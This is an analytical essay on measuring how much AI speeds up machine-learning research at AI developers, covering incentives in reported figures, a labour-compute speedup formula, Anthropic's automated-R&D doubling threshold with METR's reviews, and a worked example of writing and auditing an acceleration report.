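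Companies have incentives to report both low and high figures. If a high figure would trigger safety duties that delay a model, the teams working on the model have reason to keep the figure low. If the company is selling shares, a high figure impresses investors, and staff who own shares benefit. These pressures don't cancel out, because they can affect different figures. A team preparing a safety report might rate borderline items AL3, while one preparing an investor presentation rates similar items AL4. Moving one in five AL4 items down a level would cut Anthropic's August share from 26% to 21%, while moving one in five AL3 items up would raise it to the 39% calculated earlier.

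Neither team would have to lie, because so many items are borderline. The company can reduce the problem by having people outside both teams rate the work once, before they know where the figure will appear, and using the same figure in both documents.

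## Where machine learning research differs from software production

Unlike a software team, which delivers programs, a research team delivers knowledge about how to build better models. Although the two often use the same coding tools, a productivity measure that works for one can mislead for the other.

### Failed experiments

Some of the knowledge that research produces comes from experiments that fail. Suppose a team is deciding whether to filter its data more strictly before a large training run. A filter that works adds 100 units of value and one that doesn't subtracts 100, and the team thinks it has a 60% chance of working. Without a test, the team would use the filter and gain 20 units on average. A small experiment that gave a reliable answer would raise the average to 60, because the team would drop the filter whenever the experiment failed. All 40 extra units come from the failures,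 because when the experiment succeeds, the team does what it would have done anyway.

Counting only successful experiments would leave out the failed ones that produced this gain. But agents make it easy to run tests whose results nobody will act on, so counting every experiment would not work either. A better rule is for researchers to write down, before each run, which decision depends on it, and to count only the runs that could change a decision.

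Software companies learn from failure too. Ronny Kohavi and colleagues reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested on users improved the measure they targeted. But Microsoft could release the ideas that worked, so counting releases would have captured some of the value, whereas a research team may have nothing to release for months.

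### A few results with most of the value

Suppose one experiment in 100 produces a result worth 100 units, and each of the others is worth one. A team that runs 100 experiments a year can expect one big result, which accounts for half of the year's value. If AI lets the team run 200 equally good experiments the next year, its pace has doubled, but there is about a 40% chance that it will find no more big results than in the first year.

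Judging one team by its best results will often miss a real doubling of productivity. Counting all experiments is less noisy, but it can overstate the gain if AI helps mostly with routine work. For example, if ordinary experiments provide half the value of research, and AI triples their number but leaves the number of big results unchanged, the count roughly triples while the value only doubles. An AI developer can reduce the noise by pooling the results of all its teams over a year or more.

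Anthropic doubts that breakthroughs matter this much. It argues that ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, counts of ordinary experiments are a better guide than the example suggests. Software output is also uneven in value. In Demirer and colleagues' app store data, the number of new applications rose but their total use did not.

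### Code that nobody keeps

A researcher may write a script, read its result and never use the script again. Anthropic's figure for the share of code written by AI covers only lines merged to production, so it leaves out most of these scripts. If AI let a researcher write ten a day instead of two, her count of merged lines might not change.

Software teams have long written code that they later discard. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks advised them to "plan to throw one away". But a software team usually keeps the program that replaces its prototype, whereas a research team may keep only a chart and a paragraph. The research team therefore has to count experiments from the records of its computing cluster, and save the code and settings behind every result it relies on.

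### Compute as a second input

Researchers need processors to test their ideas, so a team that thinks and codes faster can end up waiting for machines. Greenblatt set out a rough formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

$$\text{research speedup} = \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour is the serial researcher uplift, and compute is the multiple of processing power available for experiments. The exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. With compute unchanged, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of only 1.77, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

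Kwa compares the 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold for overall AI progress, but Greenblatt meant the formula only for research on better algorithms and methods. Developers also make progress by putting more compute into each training run, which faster researchers do not directly speed up. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute, so

$$\text{overall speedup} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{research speedup} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

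A research speedup of 1.77 then makes overall progress only 1.51 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires a research speedup of 2.5, which in turn requires a researcher uplift of about 5.3.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse.

| Labour exponent | Research speedup at an uplift of 2.83 | Overall speedup at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift that doubles research | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
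|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Other estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress vary just as much. Greenblatt understands the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, to imply an uplift of about 8. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that the required uplift was roughly ten times what it had observed. If it had observed the fourfold gain that staff reported, the required uplift would be about 40, which Greenblatt finds very hard to believe. In his formula, an uplift of 8 corresponds to a labour exponent of 0.44, and an uplift of 40 to an exponent of 0.25.

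Growth in compute also makes before-and-after comparisons harder. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which by the formula raises research output about 1.6-fold on its own. The developer has to separate that gain from AI's contribution. Research can also speed up a great deal before AI's contribution alone reaches a threshold. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5, and research is 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's contribution reaches 2.

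Ordinary software teams now face a milder version of this limit, because agents' token bills and busy test servers can slow them down. But most could double their spending on processors without finishing the next feature much sooner.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, with diminishing returns. He thinks this is roughly right for increases below thirtyfold. The table compares his formula with cases where labour and compute are harder or easier to substitute for each other, using the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and holding compute fixed.

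| Elasticity of substitution | Research speedup at an uplift of 2.83 | Research speedup at an uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 1.77 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 5.5 |

The elasticity hardly mattered when uplift was below 3, but it matters a lot at the twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff now report. With an elasticity of 0.5, the research speedup cannot exceed 2.2, however fast people work.

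The main reason to expect a low elasticity is that an idea is of little use until somebody has tested it, and small tests can mislead. For example, the Claude agents' method for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly from a small experiment to production-scale models. But researchers with more time can choose better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and make the training code faster, so that each processor-hour tests more. If agents made a developer's training code run 1.3 times as fast, that would be like buying 30% more processors.

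The data do not settle how easily compute and labour can substitute for each other in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates this using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, compute and labour substitute easily for each other. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, they are complements. According to The Indian Express, METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

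### A tool that helps to build its successor

Anthropic wants to measure how much Claude speeds up the work of developing Claude. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

A better AI model can write the training code, run the experiments and produce data for the model that replaces it. Software tools also help build their successors. Programmers have long compiled new versions of a compiler with the old one, and companies that make coding tools use them to write the next release. But a faster compiler mostly saves its developers waiting time.

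This feedback quickly makes measurements out of date. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, so a three-month trial of Model 2 or Model 3 would have ended after a better model existed. An average over a year can also understate the current pace. For example, if progress sped up steadily from 1.2 to 2.6 times its old rate over twelve months, the average would be only 1.9.

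A randomised trial would measure only part of AI's effect on machine learning research. If Anthropic took Claude away from half of its researchers for a month, those researchers would still be working on models that Claude had helped to build. The trial would measure the benefit of Claude's current help but miss the accumulated benefit of its earlier help. A trend in model capabilities includes both.

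People outside the company have a further problem because they see only the released models. Mowshowitz points out that, from those alone, progress could look like one jump in capability at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes the faster trend clear.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on its assessment, explains the current version of Anthropic's test in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She writes that the company's policy sets two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

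Anthropic's public position moved closer to the threshold during 2026.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | "Well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI |
| August | Public risk report | Research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | Internal measures do not show a sustained doubling caused by AI |
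| Early November | Stock market listing documents | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |

According to the April card, the acceleration was mainly in engineering, not in research judgement. Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and attributed those gains to human research, but it withheld the details. In September, Anthropic added that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its researchers and engineers. That card is no longer the newest, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Announcements*).

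The public August report was firmer than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

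Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed this threshold. METR's central estimate is that progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains why METR mostly credits AI. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted.

The answer also depends on how the test treats a speedup that AI only partly caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7. Anthropic would be well below the threshold if AI alone had to double the pace of progress, but almost at it if the overall pace had to double and AI only had to be the main cause.

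### How the test fits with staff estimates

In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain according to its staff, but an overall speedup well short of two. Greenblatt calculated that a true fourfold uplift would give an overall speedup of 1.75, which is hard to describe as well short of two. His own guess of 1.55 for the uplift gives an overall speedup of about 1.18, within Amodei's range of 15–20%. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AI Futures team had a similar view of the uplift.

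The gap was larger in October. A twelvefold uplift would make overall progress almost three times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, but METR measured progress as 1.9 times as fast. By the same formula, that corresponds to an uplift of only about 4.7 times, even if AI caused all of the acceleration.

Staff may be overstating their gains by a factor of two or three, which is plausible given METR's earlier trials. Compute could also be harder to replace than Greenblatt assumes. With an elasticity of 0.5, a true twelvefold uplift gives a research speedup of 2.0 and an overall speedup of about 1.7, which fits METR's findings well. The two figures also use different baselines, which may explain some of the gap.

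Cotra's explanation is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up a faster pace takes more and more labour. She estimates that doubling progress takes an uplift of about 4 to 9 at the start, and that keeping it doubled after several months takes perhaps 10. On that view, the staff estimate could be roughly right.

Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how it calculates an overall speedup from staff estimates and code counts. Kwa noted in July that the method was not public. The company's analysis, which McCandlish promised in November, would be the natural place to explain it.

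### Evidence from research tasks

Anthropic has also tested its models directly on parts of research. With each release, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

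A footnote in *When AI builds itself* warns against reading Claude's 52-fold speedup as a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Claude removed about 98% of the running time. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from a developer's real training code, so it is very unlikely to have that much left to remove.

The multiplier also exaggerates the difference between the models. Opus 4 left about a third of the original running time and Mythos Preview left about 2%, so the newer model removed a further 31% or so of the original running time. Anthropic recommends using the task to compare models with one another and with the human, which is reasonable. The results are good evidence that models are getting much better at optimising a fixed target, but hardly any evidence of how well they choose the target.

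Anthropic's comparison of next steps comes closer to measuring judgement. The models saw only the session up to the chosen moment, while the judge, a separate Claude, had seen how the session turned out. When the researcher had gone down a wrong path, the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. When the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

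Suppose Mythos Preview chose every next step, and both results applied to it. The judge would prefer its choices overall only if the researcher had gone wrong at more than about two-thirds of all moments. Few researchers can go wrong that often, so the models would be more useful as a second opinion for researchers who already suspect they are stuck.

The judge knew that the researcher's path had been a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion to see whether it was better. Almost any alternative may look good beside a known mistake. Anthropic could check this by asking other researchers for suggestions at the same moments. If those suggestions also beat the original choice 64% of the time, the result would be due more to how Anthropic picked the moments than to Claude.

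In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole projects by giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A count of finished projects would have recorded two successes. Similarly, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Two projects are too few to estimate a rejection rate, since authors who would accept half of such projects would still reject both a quarter of the time.

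In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A success rate that includes those tasks measures the combined performance of the system and its supervisors, so a developer should also publish the share that succeeded without help. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An evaluator could not check that goal with predefined tasks, since choosing the tasks is much of a researcher's job.

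### What carries over and what is easier

Several problems with measuring software productivity apply almost unchanged to machine learning research. An agent can raise the number of experiments by testing 50 settings where five would do, just as an engineer can split one code change into several. Results can pile up waiting for someone to check them. An AI developer also still has to estimate what its staff would have done without AI.

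Machine learning research has one clear measurement advantage over software production, because developers can score every model on the same tests, while no common scale exists for a payroll system and a photo editor. A developer can also measure how much compute it needs to train a model to a fixed score. If it needed 100 units last year and needs 25 now, its methods have become four times as efficient, however much code its staff wrote.

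Estimates based on benchmarks depend on how the analyst uses the results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimated speedup of 1.9 times ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's main estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

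The other advantage is that computers run the experiments and can record them. A cluster's logs show who started each run, with which settings, on how many processors and for how long. If a team also recorded its working hours, it could have agents and their supervisors repeat a random sample of its experiments from 2023, starting from the code as it was then. Comparing the time they need with the time people took would mean that the hours without AI come from records instead of memory. The sample should include only unpublished experiments, since a model may have learned the results of published ones in training.

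## Writing and checking an acceleration report: a worked example

A company that starts from the data it already has will usually report code, because its systems record code automatically. The goal-question-metric method starts from a goal and works toward the data needed. Victor Basili of the University of Maryland and his colleagues developed it to study defects in software projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

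### From goal to metric

In *The Goal Question Metric Approach*, Basili, Caldiera and Rombach describe a method in which a team states its goal, lists questions whose answers would show whether it has met the goal, and then picks metrics that answer them. A goal has a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. In their example, a team wants to improve (purpose) the timeliness (issue) of its handling of change requests (object), as the project manager sees it (viewpoint). One question is whether the team is getting faster, and its metric is the current average handling time divided by the baseline average, times 100. If requests averaged ten days last year and average eight now, the result is 80. Another metric is the manager's own opinion.

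They reject starting with metrics because software has too many things that could be counted, and nobody can say what a count means without knowing the goal.

Goethert and Hayes (2001), in *Experiences in Implementing Measurement Programs*, add a step from their work at the Software Engineering Institute. Before choosing data, the team sketches the chart that will answer each question and writes down which decisions depend on it. They also describe organisations that declared success after finishing every planned task, without checking whether the tasks had achieved the goal. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated every team's use of agents as proof that research is faster.

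### Why companies abandon measurement programmes

Goethert and Hayes cite data from Howard Rubin of Rubin Systems, who found that four in five software measurement programmes failed. He defined success as lasting more than two years and affecting business decisions, so a programme that answered its question in a year and then stopped would count as a failure. Rubin attributed most failures to organisational rather than technical problems. Some programmes had no link to business goals, seemed unfair to staff or cost too much. Others lost their management sponsor or produced numbers that nobody acted on.

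For *Conceptual Simplicity Meets Organizational Complexity* (1998), Herbsleb and Grinter interviewed people on seven projects at a large corporation that wanted just four metrics from every software team: size in function points, months of effort, time to release, and serious defects in the first six months. At least two earlier metrics programmes there had disappeared. A six-page document explained the purpose of the new one, but no interviewee mentioned the document.

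People guessed at the purpose instead. Those who thought nobody would use the data spent as little time on it as possible. Others feared that managers would use it to compare projects, and several took the demand for uniform definitions as evidence of this. They therefore interpreted unclear definitions in their own favour. For example, "customer found defects" could mean defects that customers reported or all defects found after release, and whenever this came up in the interviews, the team had chosen the smaller number. Nobody regarded this as cheating, because the choice seemed arbitrary and they expected others to do the same.

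The effort figures came from the payroll system, which left out unpaid overtime. An AI developer that measured hours from payroll records would overstate its productivity if staff had begun working unpaid evenings to supervise agents.

### The laboratory's goal and questions

Suppose a laboratory with 200 research staff is preparing a report on July to September 2026. The goal is to tell the committee that decides on extra safety precautions whether AI has doubled the pace of the laboratory's research on better training methods. The goal excludes product work and larger training runs. The report will not break any figure down by person or team.

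The laboratory derives four questions and chooses how to answer each:

- Is research faster than before AI did much of the work? The laboratory measures how long it takes to halve the compute needed to train a model to a fixed test score.
- How much staff time does AI save? Staff use AI to repeat 40 randomly chosen, unpublished experiments from 2024, and the laboratory compares their hours with the 2024 records.
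- How much of the work does AI do? A model rates 400 randomly chosen items of work on Epoch AI's scale, and the laboratory calculates AI's share of merged research code.
- Are the results as reliable as before? Staff recheck a random 50 of the results that the laboratory relied on.

The laboratory includes AI's share of the work because a faster pace with little AI involvement would need some other explanation.

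### Choices to make before seeing the results

The laboratory writes its definitions into a dated plan and gives a copy to an outside body before the quarter starts. It also tries them on an old quarter, because a trial can expose flaws in a definition. Goethert and Hayes defined the end of a project as the customer's sign-off on the final test, but in a pilot some customers began using the software and never signed.

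**Who counts as a contributor.** In an average quarter of 2024, the laboratory had 120 research staff, and 150 people merged 1.2 million lines of research code. This quarter it had 200 research staff, and 360 people merged 18 million lines. Lines merged per member of the research staff rose ninefold, from 10,000 to 90,000. Lines per person who merged code rose about 6.3-fold, from 8,000 to 50,000. The plan specifies dividing by everyone who merged code, because dividing by research staff credits them with code written by others. Neither figure corrects for verbosity.

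The laboratory uses 2023 and 2024 as its baseline period, when its staff wrote nearly all their code by hand. An unusually slow baseline makes any later speedup look larger. Infobae reports that METR raised this concern about its own estimate for Anthropic, because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

To attribute code to AI, the laboratory compares merged lines with the logs of its AI tools. This quarter 78% of lines match the AI logs, 13% match records of typing or of ordinary code generators, and 9% match nothing. The plan requires the laboratory to report the unmatched lines separately, so it reports AI's share as between 78% and 87%.

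The laboratory uses one saved version of a model to rate the work all year, and will check its replacement for rater drift. The result also depends on the list of task types. Anthropic built the list for its index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July 2026 records and sorted into 542 categories at several levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A list from a recent month will include many tasks that people took on because AI had made them easy, so the laboratory makes one list from 2024 and another from 2026. AI leads 22% of the work on the older list and 31% on the newer one.

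Goethert and Hayes reproduce a form for defining metrics that includes a field for when the organisation will stop collecting each one. The laboratory will drop AI's share of code after two quarters above 95%, because the share can then barely rise further. The laboratory may not drop a measure early to avoid reporting an embarrassing result.

**How to restate old figures.** A change of method can look like a change in pace. Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR estimated it at 1.9. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that when METR enlarged its test of AI abilities from 170 tasks to 228, it also worked out how much of the change in results came from its new testing software.

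The laboratory recalculates earlier quarters whenever it changes a method. Last quarter it left out unreleased models and reported that research was 1.6 times as fast as in the baseline period. This quarter it includes them and reports 2.2. Last quarter's figure would have been 1.8 by the new method, so the like-for-like rise is from 1.8 to 2.2.

### What the results allow the laboratory to say

The pace figure covers the six months to September, because a single quarter has too few training runs.

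| Measure | Earlier | Now | Result, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halve the compute for a fixed score | 8.8 months | 4.0 months | 2.2 times as fast (1.4 to 3.3) |
| Staff hours for the 40 experiments | 3,200 | 1,230 | 2.6 times as fast (1.9 to 3.5) |
| Work that AI leads, on the 2026 list | 12% a year ago | 31% | 31% (26% to 36%) |
| Wrong results among 50 rechecked | 3 | 8 | 16% (7% to 29%) |

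The laboratory has to convert the first two results before it can compare them with a doubling. Research staff had 1.2 times as many processors as the old growth rate would have given them. By the labour and compute formula, the extra processors account for a speedup of about 1.09, and removing this from the first result leaves 2.0 (1.3 to 3.0). By the same formula, the 2.6-fold saving in staff time amounts to a research speedup of 1.7, with a range of 1.2 to 2.4 because the exponent on labour could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

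Research seems to be going twice as fast, but the time AI saves explains only part of the speedup. A lucky discovery could account for the rest. The repeated experiments could also miss some of AI's benefit, because they are all the kind people were willing to do by hand in 2024.

The audit does not settle whether wrong results became more common. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap as large as three versus eight wrong results about one time in five. If the gap is real, staff produce correct results about 2.3 times as fast, rather than 2.6.

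The plan also says how to reach a conclusion, so the laboratory doesn't have to choose weights. It will say that AI has doubled the pace if both converted ranges lie entirely above 2, and that AI has not if both lie entirely below 2. In any other case it will say that it cannot rule out a doubling, and the committee will start a review. The summary could read:

> The laboratory's research went about 2.0 times as fast as in 2023–24 (range 1.3 to 3.0), after allowing for extra compute. The staff time that AI saved accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times (1.2 to 2.4). The share of wrong results may have risen, but the audit was too small to tell. The laboratory cannot rule out that AI has doubled the pace of its research, and the committee has started a review.

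The 6.3-fold rise in code belongs in an appendix, since it answers none of the four questions.

### Reading the report as an outside checker

A checker can begin with the dated plan, which takes an afternoon to read and may show that the other figures mean little. The checker reads the laboratory's internal estimates last so that they don't influence the checker's own.

| Question | Sign that the answer is wrong | Data to ask for |
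|---|---|---|
| Did the laboratory make any choices after it saw the results? | A definition differs from the plan, or a planned measure is missing | Every dated version of the plan |
| Does the baseline inflate the speedup? | The 2.2 falls a long way when the checker leaves out 2023 | Compute and scores for every training run since January 2023, including failed and unreleased ones |
| Does the 2.6 measure AI's help alone? | Staff repeat old experiments faster than the 2024 records even without AI | Hours for all 40 experiments, including any that staff gave up on |
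| Who did the work? | People who rate the same items put AI's share outside 26–36%, or most of the unmatched code turns out to be handwritten | The 400 items with their ratings, and a random sample of the unmatched lines |
| How many results are wrong? | Staff chose which results to recheck, or left out large runs | The full list of results the laboratory relied on, and the notes on the 50 |
| What did the laboratory's own staff conclude? | An internal estimate differs from the published one | Internal reviews and earlier drafts |

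Asking for internal reviews is realistic, since Anthropic gave METR an internal review of its February risk report and some results of its monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Earlier drafts and private versions also matter, because METR judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

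Suppose the checker's data shows that the compute needed for the fixed score halved every 12 months in 2023 and every 7 months in 2024. Compared with 2024 alone, research is 1.75 times as fast, or 1.6 times after adjusting for the extra processors. The pace was also rising before AI did much of the work, so some of the later rise may be part of that older trend.

The checker can test this with a method from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fits several curves to past data and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. If a curve fitted only to the runs of 2023 and 2024 predicts the 2026 runs well, the laboratory has little evidence that AI changed the trend. But the checker shouldn't replace the laboratory's baseline after seeing which baseline gives the lower figure. It is fairer to publish both figures and have the laboratory justify its baseline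 before the next report.

Staff already knew how each of the 40 repeated experiments had been designed, so they would have been quicker even without AI. At the checker's request, they repeat ten others without it, which takes 640 hours rather than the recorded 800. This reduces AI's estimated time saving from 2.6-fold to about 2.1-fold, and the estimated research speedup from 1.7 to 1.5. The true saving may be smaller still, because staff who have relied on AI for two years are probably slower by hand than they were in 2024.

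Both corrections lower the estimates. A checker should look just as hard for errors that made the estimates too low, because a laboratory facing costly safety duties has little reason to point them out.

After the corrections, the ranges are about 1.0 to 2.4 for the pace and 1.1 to 2.1 for AI's help, so the laboratory still cannot rule out a doubling. If AI's time saving were exactly 2.1-fold, the research speedup would be between 1.2 and 1.7 for any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7. Repeating about 55 experiments instead of 40 would bring the top of the range for AI's help below 2, provided that the correction for repeating old work was exact. That correction rests on only ten experiments, so the checker should first ask for more repeats without AI.
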